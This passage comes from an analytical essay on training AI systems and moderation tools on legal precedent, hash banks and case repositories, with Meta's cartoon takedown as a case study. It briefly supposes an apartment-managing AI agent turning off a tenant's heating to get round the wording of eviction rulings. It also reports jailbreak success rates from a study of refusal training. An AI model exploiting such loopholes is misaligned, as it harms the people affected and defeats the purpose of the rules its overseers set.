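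The forum needed a common definition of terrorist content because governments and companies disagree about who is a terrorist. It initially limited the store to material from groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. Diplomats had drawn up that list so countries could freeze assets and block travel. The committee that lists people and groups tied to al-Qaeda and ISIS works by consensus, so any of the Council's fifteen members can keep a name off.

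Because they used the UN list, companies didn't have to decide for themselves which armed groups were legitimate, and a single government couldn't simply add its opponents. But the terrorist groups on the list were overwhelmingly Islamist, and violent white supremacists were largely missing. A platform that relied on the store would catch propaganda from Islamist extremists much more reliably than from white supremacists, even if every moderator applied the rules correctly.

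After a white supremacist carried out the Christchurch attack, the forum created a procedure for sharing fingerprints of footage that attackers film. It later expanded the store to include attackers' manifestos and some other material. These changes filled an obvious gap, but they also gave the forum and its members more say over what the store includes, because a manifesto can qualify even if its author doesn't belong to a group on the UN list.

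An outsider can't check the store by reading it, because a fingerprint is a string of characters that doesn't show whether the original was a recruitment video or a news report that used a clip from one. Someone with a copy of a file could compute its fingerprint and look for a match, but only if the forum gave them access. To find out how often members add the wrong material, an auditor would need a random sample of the original files and, for each, the name of the company that submitted it and its reason.

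## Arguments for and against using precedent to guide AI

Even a complete and public collection of rulings might be the wrong thing for an AI system to learn from. Some legal scholars think it is the right thing, and not only for systems that work in courts. They want AI models in general, including an assistant that shops or writes letters for someone, to take guidance from the law. Their argument for using past rulings goes roughly like this:

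1. General rules leave many cases open.
2. Past rulings by legitimate institutions record a society's considered judgments about such cases.
3. A model can learn those judgments faithfully.
4. Where a rule leaves a case open, a model should follow its society's considered judgments, not those of the company that built it.

So models should learn from past rulings.

Nobody defends exactly this argument. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes that AI learn from public law as a whole, with statutes as the main evidence of what citizens value and court rulings as examples of how to apply them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Caputo, a lead author of that survey, focuses more on precedent in his own essay, comparing it to training data. A judge and a model both extend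 patterns from past examples to a new case, and both need a way to choose when several extensions fit.

### Why rules need cases, and cases need principles

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's toy car. Even rules with numbers in them can be interpreted in different ways. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets differed significantly.

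Rules for AI models have the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model on little more than the principle that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved fairly well. But Caputo notes that the researchers themselves worried that this approach leaves the model to interpret the principle, and that its interpretation will depend on the culture and period of its training data.

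The claim that past cases fill the gaps is harder to support. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church as an example to his son. The boy can't tell which parts of the action to copy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy, admits that any two cases have countless similarities and differences. In the refund experiment, a shower that runs cold after ten minutes resembles a broken shower in one way and a slow elevator in another. The earlier refunds don't establish which similarity matters.

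Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought judges need moral principles to interpret precedent. In his theory, a judge first rules out any interpretation that doesn't fit most of the important precedents, then picks the remaining one that shows the legal record in its best moral light.

Sunstein is more wary of grand principles. He points out that people can often agree on a result and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about deeper principles. One housing official might accept a sick tenant's late application out of compassion, and another because evictions cost the city more than rent support. Both could sign a ruling that illness excuses a two-week delay. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement and thinks it helps people with different values live under the same law.

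Sunstein illustrates the danger of high-level principles with *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a woman against her will. He blames Justice Holmes for starting from a very general idea of public welfare without testing it against more modest principles that could explain the earlier cases. That seems fair, but Holmes also used precedent, comparing sterilization to compulsory vaccination, which the Court had already upheld. The analogy to a respectable ruling did not prevent the decision, and it made the result look more lawful.

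By 2001 Sunstein had accepted that analogies need principles to determine which similarities count. Caputo therefore recommends using both in AI, with principles guiding the comparison of cases and cases making the principles more specific. This is sensible, but it weakens the argument for precedent, because developers still have to get some values from elsewhere if rulings alone can't establish which similarities matter.

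### Where a ruling gets its legitimacy

Nay prefers law to ethics partly because philosophers disagree and, unlike legislatures and courts, have no procedure for settling their disagreements or for updating a theory when society's values change. Legislators can lose their jobs if they misread the public, so Nay treats legislation as something like a weighted summary of opinion polls. He concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power", but considers law the most legitimate source of society's values available to a computer.

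The point about elections supports statutes much better than rulings. US federal judges have life tenure, so they don't lose their jobs for misreading the public. Caputo points out that Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's decision, at least outside constitutional law. But Congress has never considered most rulings, so leaving one alone doesn't necessarily mean it approves. The link to voters is weaker still for a visa officer's refusal, and there is none for a Meta reviewer's decision to remove a post. The argument from legitimacy therefore covers only a small part of the records that institutions use to build AI systems.

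Another objection is that a ruling's legitimacy comes from the procedure that produced it and doesn't carry over to a model that learns from its text. A tenant who loses in court has had notice of the claim, a chance to speak, a reasoned answer and usually a right to appeal. These protections are much of the reason she should accept the result even if she thinks it is wrong. If a model refuses another tenant based on that ruling, the second tenant gets none of them. Courts also apply old rulings to people who took no part in them, but those people can argue that their case is different, and the judge has to consider the argument.

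Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, though they acknowledge that current methods of explaining a model's outputs are often unreliable. An agency could also have the model draft decisions while keeping hearings and appeals. The decisions would then get their legitimacy mostly from the hearings, and the past rulings would mainly save time.

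The objection is much weaker when the model isn't deciding anyone's rights. A landlord can read old rulings to learn how to treat a tenant lawfully, and nobody thinks this requires a hearing. An AI assistant that helps the landlord write a letter can use the rulings in the same way. Most of Kolt and colleagues' examples are of this kind, such as a coding agent that checks copyright licenses before it builds a website.

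### People who had no part in the rulings

The US Constitution did not protect women's right to vote until 1920, and for much of the nineteenth century a married woman in many states could not sue in her own name. The judges who ruled on married women's property in that period deliberated carefully, but they were men. Exclusion is less complete today, but courts still issue few rulings on the claims of people who can't afford a lawyer or who settle.

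Nay recognizes this problem and proposes that researchers estimate how far public law expresses the views of historically marginalized groups. A developer could then give more weight to rulings that express those views better. But courts don't publish such weights, so the developer would have to choose them, and using law was supposed to spare companies this sort of choice.

Some judgments are also less settled than they look. In 1993 Sunstein gave *Roe v. Wade*, which had recognized a constitutional right to abortion, as an example of a fixed point from which lawyers could reason. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A model trained on case law in 2021 would have learned from many rulings based on *Roe*, some of them by judges who disagreed with it but had to follow it. Counting those rulings can't show which judges agreed with *Roe* and which were only bound by it.

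### What faithful learning would involve

Even a model that always recognized overruled cases would have to learn more than the most common answer.

Caputo calls today's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, "majoritarian machines" because their output tends to reflect the dominant view in their training data. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Dworkin thought judges should usually respect majority opinion but give it much less weight when such rights are at stake. Caputo wants models to have higher-level principles of this kind, including protection for minorities, but says it isn't clear how to instill them through training.

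A model might also learn the wording of the law and miss its purpose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that an advanced AI agent could look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid. Suppose courts have repeatedly stopped landlords from changing the locks on tenants who owe rent, and no ruling mentions heating. A model that manages apartments might turn off the heating instead. A judge would see that this is another way of forcing the tenant out.

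The opposite mistake is to apply the law more strictly than anyone intended. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers usually expect only partial enforcement. Police often let off a driver who speeds to a hospital, and no ruling results. A self-driving car that learned from traffic rulings would therefore learn from cases where drivers were punished, without any examples of drivers whom the police sensibly let off.

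Using precedent also requires choosing which society's judgments the model should follow. If a developer in California runs a model on servers in Ireland for a landlord in Ontario, three bodies of law might apply. Kolt and colleagues say the applicable law could depend on the location of the developer, the user, the servers or the people affected, but they don't choose among these. The choice matters most where the laws conflict, which is often where people's values differ too.

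Finally, courts can overrule their own decisions, and a trained model won't reflect the change until someone updates it or gives it the newer rulings to consult. This is an objection to Nay's argument that an AI system designed around law would stay up to date automatically as the law changed. Relying on AI could also reduce the number of new rulings. Courts usually reconsider a rule because someone loses and appeals. If a model settles most claims by predicting what a court would do, fewer people may go to court, which would give judges fewer chances to change their minds.

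### A model trained on every ruling up to 1850

Suppose a developer trains a model only on American rulings, using every one issued through the end of 1850. The model identifies without error what each court held, which courts bind which others, and which rulings were still good law at that date. The United States already had many of the features that defenders of precedent admire, including elected legislatures, appeals and written reasons for rulings.

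If asked whether one person may own another, the model would answer that it depends on the state, and that 15 of the 31 states allow it. The rulings it learned from would include some that limited slavery. In 1836, for example, Massachusetts's highest court freed a six-year-old girl whose owner had brought her there on a visit. The rulings would also include *State v. Mann* (1829), in which North Carolina's supreme court held that a man who had hired an enslaved woman and shot her as she ran away could not be convicted of assaulting her. Judge Thomas Ruffin admitted that the rule was harsh but applied it anyway, and the model would learn from such cases that judges sometimes regret a result without changing it.

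Updating an AI model with newer rulings can make it worse. In January 1850, a St. Louis jury freed Dred Scott, following earlier Missouri rulings that had freed enslaved people whose owners took them to live on free soil. Missouri's supreme court abandoned those precedents and reversed the verdict in 1852, and the US Supreme Court also ruled against Scott in 1857. A model updated every year would have moved further from the right answer between 1850 and 1857. It took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to abolish slavery nationwide.

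The developer could add a principle such as "all men are created equal", which had been in the Declaration of Independence since 1776. But this model has learned its English from court rulings, so it would also learn from them whom "all men" includes. Anthropic's researchers saw the same problem in "good for humanity".

Dworkin's method seems more promising because it rejects any interpretation that doesn't state a principle of justice. But slaveholders' lawyers could offer respect for property as their principle. Dworkin's ideal judge would see that respect for property can't justify owning people, but would be using a sense of justice that the model can't learn from these rulings. Caputo notes a similar gap in real models, which don't apply their own moral tests to the patterns they find during pre-training.

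Better evidence about slavery was available in 1850, but little of it was in the rulings. Southern courts generally did not let Black people testify against white people. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, published his first autobiography in 1845. Adding his book and others like it would give the model first-hand accounts of slavery and arguments against it. But slavery's defenders wrote books too, so the model would need a basis for accepting Douglass's account other than how many pages each side had published.

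To reject slavery reliably, the model needs a principle that nobody may own another person, enough evidence or examples to understand that this covers enslaved people, and an instruction that the principle outranks the rulings. Someone has to make these choices on moral grounds because case law can't settle them, and many judges of the time would have opposed them.

Real models reject slavery, but their training data includes Douglass, modern historians and the Thirteenth Amendment, and their developers train them to treat people as equals. Their good answers about slavery are therefore little evidence that a model can get its basic values from rulings. Today's courts are probably making some mistakes that will look terrible in 2150, and developers can't correct for them unless someone already recognizes them as mistakes.

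### Use by an unjust state

South Africa under apartheid had trained judges, published rulings and appeals. A model that learned faithfully from those rulings would have helped the government enforce racial segregation. Defenders of legal alignment can reply that they recommend it for democracies under the rule of law, but the training method works equally well in any country. Most people allowed to vote in the United States in 1850, when slavery was legal in many states, might also have considered their country a democracy under the rule of law.

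Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure whether it would comply with a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections. They also worry that a model free to choose which laws to follow would undermine the equal application of law. One answer they consider is aligning AI with international human rights where national law violates them.

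That would settle the 1850 case, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits slavery. It would help less with the tax law, because people who agree on a right to equal treatment can disagree about whether a particular tax violates it. A court would have to decide, and the merit of its ruling would also be uncertain. An unjust government could also leave human rights out of its model.

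Other ways of guiding AI share this weakness, since the same government could write its own principles or hire its own raters. But automating the work of courts and agencies carries the extra risk of removing officials who can delay an unjust order, interpret it narrowly or resign. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines working properly are "embodiments of law". A state that replaces its officials with models that always follow precedent no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse.

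### Company principles and paid raters

Defenders of precedent can accept many of these objections and still ask what developers should use instead. Two common alternatives are having people, often paid, rate a model's answers and having a company write principles for the model to follow. Raters don't hear from the people their ratings will affect, and they seldom have to defend their ratings in public. Caputo cites a description of their influence as "the tyranny of the crowdworker".

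Company principles are easier to examine, but the company can change them when it likes. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, which set out the model's principles, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version no longer incorporates such legal texts. The change may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to make it. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*, it had to publish its reasons, and three justices published a dissent disputing them.

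Anthropic has also asked about 1,000 members of the public to suggest and vote on principles for its model. The company's researchers reduced these to 75, roughly half of which overlapped with the company's own. This gave more people a say, but Caputo observes that the majority's choices would govern the model for everyone, including a sizable group that had disagreed on important points. A court can protect a minority against the majority, though courts have often failed to do so.

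On the other hand, a list of 75 principles is easier to scrutinize than millions of court rulings, because anyone can read the list in a few minutes and object to a specific principle. A developer who trains a model on rulings still decides which courts and years to include and how much weight each gets, and outsiders are less likely to notice a bad decision because nobody can read all the rulings. Using case law makes a model answerable to more people only if the developer publishes these choices and lets others challenge them.

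The defenders' conclusions are more modest than the four-step argument. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, and Nay keeps a secondary role for ethics. A modest version for precedent would let a model use current rulings to interpret an existing rule in an unclear case, and get its basic values from somewhere else. The housing office's rulings could then help a model decide whether a doctor's note excuses a two-week delay, but not whether a deadline that shuts out sick tenants is fair.

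## Building a set of precedents on purpose

Even for that limited job, the housing office could build a set of precedents instead of relying on the ten rulings it happens to have. It could pick cases that raise hard questions, write new ones where its files have gaps, and record who judged them. China's Supreme People's Court centrally selects the cases for its database. Several research projects have tried to give more people a say by building new collections of cases or letting users choose whose past judgments count.

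### From one question to a set of cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a four-step process and illustrate it with requests for legal advice. They began by gathering seed cases, which are questions people might plausibly ask an AI system. They collected 33, many from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a company that makes free mobile games asks what its legal strategy should be. The games have millions of American players, and the company makes money from small in-game purchases, advertisements and selling players' data.

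Next, experts name the facts that would change the appropriate response. Twenty legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers, met in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of response: a warning that the question breaks the content policy, a refusal that sends the user to a professional, general advice, a detailed answer that cites specific laws, and a follow-up question. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether children play, what data it collects, what its terms of service contain, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

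A language model then writes variants of the case that differ in one of these facts. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the game company's question and told it to vary what the advertisers do. In its three versions, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. The rest of the case stays much the same, so if people judge the versions differently, the advertisers' conduct is probably the reason. Ordinary records of past rulings rarely contain such closely matched cases, so it is hard to tell from them which similarities matter.

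Finally, members of the public, working online for pay, see a case with all five kinds of response. They rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct details that GPT-4 got wrong. Suppose they prefer the detailed answer when the advertisers collect nothing, but the follow-up question when the advertisers share data. The repository would store both judgments, and a model could look them up when a similar company asks for advice.

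The paper doesn't test whether a model with such a repository gives better answers. Feng and colleagues were still working out how to tell when they had enough judgments, and they didn't explain what to do if the public likes a response that the lawyers consider dangerous. That could easily happen with legal advice, because people who need it often can't tell when it is wrong.

### Making people follow the cases

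Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a way of using past decisions to decide new cases. A search program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new case's. A person or a language model selects the ones that apply, and the most common outcome among them becomes the decision. A reviewer who selects three removals and two approvals has to remove the comment, even if they would have approved it. If the selected cases are tied, the decision follows the one most similar to the new case.

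Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users to decide whether to keep or remove comments in communities they belonged to. Another 60 people, recruited through a survey site, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo also did both tasks. For comparison, some participants, and the model in a separate run, worked from written rules instead of cases. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the average rating from people with similar experience of toxic posts.

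| Decisions to reproduce | Gain from cases over rules, people | Gain from cases over rules, GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit community about video games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit community about the coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit community that judges personal disputes | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
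| Toxicity, raters who had been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

The researchers also asked the human participants for their own decisions after they had read the cases. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were no more accurate than decisions based on rules, so the cases helped only when people had to follow them. The exception was the community that judges personal disputes, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones.

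These are large gains, but the test favored past cases over guidelines because the past cases and the correct answers came from the same record. If a community's moderators tend to remove sarcastic comments that no rule forbids, that habit shows up in the past cases but not in the guidelines. A method that copies the habit then scores well, even if the habit is bad. For toxicity, both groups of raters had the same written rules, so the rules couldn't reflect any difference between the groups. Some samples were also tiny. The coronavirus result for people comes from one batch of ten comments.

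### Choosing whose judgments count

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user of a model decide whose labels it should follow. Their dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. They trained a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would rate a comment that none of them had seen. The user then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system picks raters who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries, takes the median result, and labels the comment toxic if that result is 1 or more.

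Suppose six of twelve jurors belong to a group that a joke makes fun of. The model predicts that they would rate the joke 1.4 on average and that the other six would rate it 0.4. The jury's average is 0.9, so the joke stays up. If two seats move from the second group to the first, the average rises to 1.07 and the joke comes down. The system can automatically find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows the user how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

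The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew only which groups the raters belonged to was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits the earlier Wikipedia experiment, where training a classifier on men's rather than women's ratings made little difference. It suggests that filling seats by race or gender is a crude way to choose between opinions.

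Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Reddit and the chat platform Discord to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analyzed 16 of them. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the original data, and they changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Changes were more common for comments that raters had disagreed about. The researchers didn't check whether any real community would prefer the new decisions. The jurors are also predictions, not people, so they can't listen to each other and change their minds.

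### Editors who argue about the labels

Wikipedia editors can build a set of precedents with Wikibench, a tool for collecting shared examples to test AI models on. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) tried the tool for a week with twelve editors, who labeled 757 edits. Each editor says whether an edit damaged the article, whether its author meant well, and how confident they are in those answers. The group also keeps one shared label for each edit, which starts out as the first editor's answer. Anyone can change the shared label or start a public discussion about it. The label isn't decided by majority vote, because Wikipedia's norms favor discussion over polling. The individual labels stay on record beside the shared one, so later readers can see who disagreed and how sure they were.

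The editors soon changed the definition of "damaging" as well as the labels. They disagreed about an edit that added links to a passage already full of them, and realized that they defined the word differently. After discussing it, they decided that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse should count as not damaging. They also excluded edits that only administrators could see, and wrote a warning that the collection isn't a representative sample of Wikipedia edits.

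Kuo and colleagues then compared these labels with older ones, each made by a single editor. The two sets differed on 33 of the edits they checked. Five other editors discussed those edits without seeing either set, and their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels.

The new labels also changed which AI model looked better. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed Revert-Risk to replace ORES, an older service for spotting damaging edits. ORES had learned from labels that editors gave on purpose, while Revert-Risk learned from which edits other people had reverted. According to its developers, Revert-Risk was better than ORES at predicting reverts in almost all scenarios. On the Wikibench labels, however, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, where the score is the chance that a model ranks a random damaging edit above a random harmless one. In one case, Revert-Risk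 flagged an edit that had removed vandalism and that the vandal had then reverted.

Twelve volunteers can't represent all Wikipedia editors, and the gap between the scores is modest. But a developer who tested the two models only on past reverts would have picked the one that agreed less with these volunteers.

### Using cases to write rules

A group that has discussed enough cases may want to turn its conclusions into rules. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website for this and tried it in two university classes, where students wrote the policies on using AI for coursework. A student describes a specific case, votes on whether it should be allowed, and separately marks whether the current rule allows it. If most students would forbid something that the rule permits, or the reverse, the site flags the rule for editing. Keeping the two answers separate helps people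 see whether they disagree about the wording of a rule or about the case itself.

For example, one draft rule let students use AI to brainstorm projects as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. One student added a case that they thought the rule would forbid but should allow. Other students agreed, the site flagged the mismatch, and one of them rewrote the rule. After more edits, it won majority support.

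Half of each class, chosen at random, used a version of the site without the tools for cases. In the first class, 14 of the 19 policies written with PolicyCraft won majority support (74%), compared with 7 of 31 written without it (23%). In the second class, the figures were 8 of 11 (73%) and 7 of 19 (37%). The two groups in the second class wrote almost the same number of popular policies, but the PolicyCraft group wrote fewer unpopular ones. PolicyCraft also had AI writing assistants that the other version lacked, so the cases may not explain the whole difference.

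Students from outside the classes rated the policies that had won majority support and saw no significant difference in quality between the PolicyCraft policies and the others. Some found the PolicyCraft policies clearer, while others thought they were too detailed to keep track of. Discussing cases apparently helped the students in the classes agree on rules, which is valuable when the same people have to live under them, but it didn't necessarily make the rules better.

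### Cases against rules in current models

GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Chen and Zhang's experiments, is now several generations old. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how developers have started putting written policies directly into a model's instructions, where they once had to collect labeled examples. Detailed rules are now a stronger alternative to cases because newer models are much better at following them.

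*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which the researchers labeled themselves. Each model received either a detailed written policy or past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with past decisions. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42, and the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Only about 27 of these posts broke the policy, so the smallest differences aren't meaningful. Using past decisions cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, because each request had to include many old posts with their images.

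The models did best with typical examples of each kind of violation. They did much worse with the most similar past cases, which Case Law Grounding relies on, because those cases led them to flag too many posts. The setup may explain this. For each type of violation, of which Bluesky mainly uses nine, the system fetched the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had ruled against. It added only ten safe posts, which it didn't choose for their similarity, so a harmless post came with about 90 similar posts that Bluesky had flagged. Chen and Zhang's search, by contrast, could also return comments that moderators had kept, and the model could reject any case that didn't apply.

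The scoring differed too. Majumdar and colleagues judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had flagged were safe, so a model that learned Bluesky's standards perfectly from the cases would have lost points under their scoring but done well under Chen and Zhang's.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) retrieved the five most similar past decisions from the same Reddit community. These helped substantially in communities with many past decisions, and less on the benchmark's standard test.

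Developers can also use cases in training. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two small open models to refuse dangerous requests. One version of each model learned from reasoning that cited detailed safety rules, and another from reasoning based on brief rules with example cases. The researchers then tried to trick the models into answering anyway. One type of attack succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B 38% of the time after training on detailed rules and 30% after training on cases. For Deepthought-8B, the figures were 80% and 79%. A second type of attack succeeded less often against the versions of both models trained on cases, which also answered harmless requests more often.

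This is some evidence for using cases, but no version learned from the brief rules alone, so the improvement may have come from the shorter rules. Jin and colleagues got even better results by adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for refusing dangerous requests and giving their reasoning. They didn't use reinforcement learning on the versions trained on detailed rules, so that comparison can't show whether cases are better than rules.

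The big advantage that Chen and Zhang found for cases hasn't held up for strong current models given a detailed policy. Cases are probably still worth collecting where a community's standards are mostly unwritten, or where people haven't been able to agree on a rule.

### Who picks the experts, the cases and the measure of similarity?

Building a set of precedents on purpose gives a lot of power to whoever puts it together. In the game company example, the experts qualified through their degrees, licenses and professional work. Members of the public then rated how likely each response was to harm them or others who ask the same question. No one was asked about harm to the players whose data the company sells. Thousands of people could judge such cases carefully and still overlook the players because of the wording of two questions.

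The measure of similarity is easier to miss. Suppose the housing office's collection includes two cases. The office refused a tenant who applied two weeks late without a doctor's note, and accepted one who applied six weeks late with a note. A new tenant is two weeks late and has a note. The refusal is the closer case if the measure gives more weight to the length of the delay, but the acceptance is closer if it gives more weight to illness. Chen and Zhang used a general-purpose measure from OpenAI, and it settled every tie.

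*Case as Judge* (2026) relies on similarity even more heavily. Its system stores a similarity threshold for each past case, and every case similar enough to a new post to meet its threshold counts as one vote on that post. A platform can change its policy by relabeling cases, without retraining anything. But someone could also lower a case's threshold so that it counts as a vote on more posts, without changing any past ruling, and few outsiders would think to check the thresholds.

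An inherited record has the same problem, since a typing backlog determined which of the housing office's rulings counted. When people build a collection deliberately, others can at least ask them about their choices. But if experts and public votes helped shape the collection, it may look fairer than it is, and people may stop asking.

As a safeguard, organizers can publish how they chose the cases and the people. Gordon and colleagues propose that any organization using a jury-based model should publish the jury's composition and let affected people challenge it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons. They also suggest a public version of the tool so anyone can try a different jury. An institution whose system retrieves cases could list the cases behind each decision. It could also rerun each decision with a second measure of similarity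 and send it to a person if the answer changes.

Recording dissent helps as well, because a community that changes its mind can go back to the labels of those who disagreed. But one Wikibench participant worried that if disagreement were public, newcomers would follow well-known editors. PolicyCraft reduces this pressure by hiding other people's votes on a case until a user has voted.

The organizers could also draw participants at random from the people the decisions affect, which would stop them from picking their friends. The Wikibench editors had volunteered, and the raters in *Case Repositories* were to be paid online workers, so neither group was a random sample of those affected. But small random panels often miss small groups. If 5% of tenants have a disability that makes deadlines hard to meet, there is a 54% chance that a panel of twelve includes none of them. With 60 people, the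 chance falls to about 5%. The office could reserve seats instead, but somebody would have to decide which groups get them.

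## Correcting a ruling after a system has learned from it

Some precedents will turn out to be wrong, however carefully an institution chooses them. Reversing a wrong ruling helps the person it concerned but may not change what an AI system learned from it.

Suppose one of the four refusals in the housing office's system was a mistake, and the tenant wins her rent support on appeal. If nobody updates the system, it still has three acceptances and four refusals, and it keeps recommending refusal for similar tenants. Deleting the mistaken refusal produces a three-three tie. Changing it to an acceptance makes the count four to three in favor of acceptance, so the system recommends acceptance instead. Neither correction helps the eleventh tenant, whom the office has already refused, unless someone reopens her case.

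### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers with batons kicking and beating a person on the ground, above a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Facebook removed the post 16 months later, when it had three views and no complaints. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation, explained the removal in its 2022 decision *Colombian police cartoon*.

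A human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon to a media-matching bank for content from criminal organizations. Meta's process required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this bank, so either both made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform. A user who had posted it appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

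Of the 215 people who appealed the removal of the cartoon, 210 (98%) won. But the image stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time this user's post came down. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry, and the Board couldn't tell whether the engineers had told anyone who could review it. Meta only then took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining copies and canceled the penalties on users' accounts.

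Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of Meta's matching systems. So outsiders can't tell how many people lost a post and never appealed.

Far fewer than 210 successful appeals should have been enough to prompt a check of the entry. Suppose reviewers mistakenly restore one in ten images that break the rules. If they judge independently, the chance that the first five appeals over such an image all succeed is one in 100,000. Reviewers who follow the same guidance may make the same mistakes, which would make such a run more likely, but five successful appeals in a row would still be a good reason to pause the entry and check it.

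A bank can also lack an entry it should have. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes an AI-made nude image resembling an Indian public figure, which Meta didn't bank until the Board asked about it. Meta had banked a similar image resembling an American public figure because of media reports, but the media hadn't covered the Indian image. Private individuals rarely get media coverage, so they may have to find and report every copy themselves.

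### What Meta changed

The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its broader recommendations aren't binding. After the cartoon case, it recommended that Meta recheck bank entries when many appeals succeed, limit how long it takes to remove a wrong entry, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first two in part and declined the third, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022).

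Meta expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Staff can then recheck the image and move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents future removals. For some established banks, teams flagged entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. But Meta didn't commit to a common deadline for removing wrong entries, and said time limits would probably continue to vary between banks.

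Meta said it did not publish error rates because figures for individual banks could mislead people, since a later step in the process may fix an earlier error. In the cartoon case, however, that later step was appeals, which corrected 210 removals but left the cartoon in the bank. Error rates by policy could also show whether matching works worse for political speech than for, say, images of child abuse.

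Meta then made gradual progress on the other two recommendations. In February 2023, it reported small-scale tests of better ways to remove wrong entries. By May, according to Meta, at least three reviewers had to agree before an image entered a bank for some types of violation. Some teams were also checking successful appeals by hand to find wrong entries, a process Meta hoped to automate that year.

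Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes a newer system that detects when a banked item starts matching harmless content more often, so that staff can review the item. The system covers all the banks for Meta's policy on dangerous organizations, under which Meta had banked the cartoon.

In June 2025 the Oversight Board asked Meta for a similar system for banned symbols, some of which have innocent uses. For example, both neo-Nazis and some pagans use the kolovrat, a type of swastika. The Board worried that Meta was removing harmless posts and found that Meta's data weren't detailed enough to tell. Meta said it would keep its existing system, and in its report on the second half of 2025 it was still in the early stages of assessing the request.

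These changes probably make another cartoon case less likely, but nobody outside Meta can measure by how much without error rates for the banks.

Removing an entry from Meta's own bank may not be enough either. In a comment on the cartoon case, the digital rights group CDT (2022) noted it was unclear whether Meta's bank included fingerprints from the terrorism database that several companies share. If a company adds a wrong fingerprint to a shared database and later deletes it only from its own bank, other companies can keep using it.

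### Correcting other kinds of system

| Where the system keeps past rulings | How to correct one | How to find later decisions it affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media-matching bank | Delete the entry or move it to an "ignore" bank | Check which posts matched the entry |
| Store of cases for retrieval | Remove the case or correct its outcome | Check which requests retrieved the case |
| Model trained on labelled decisions | Correct the label and retrain | Run old cases through the old and new models |
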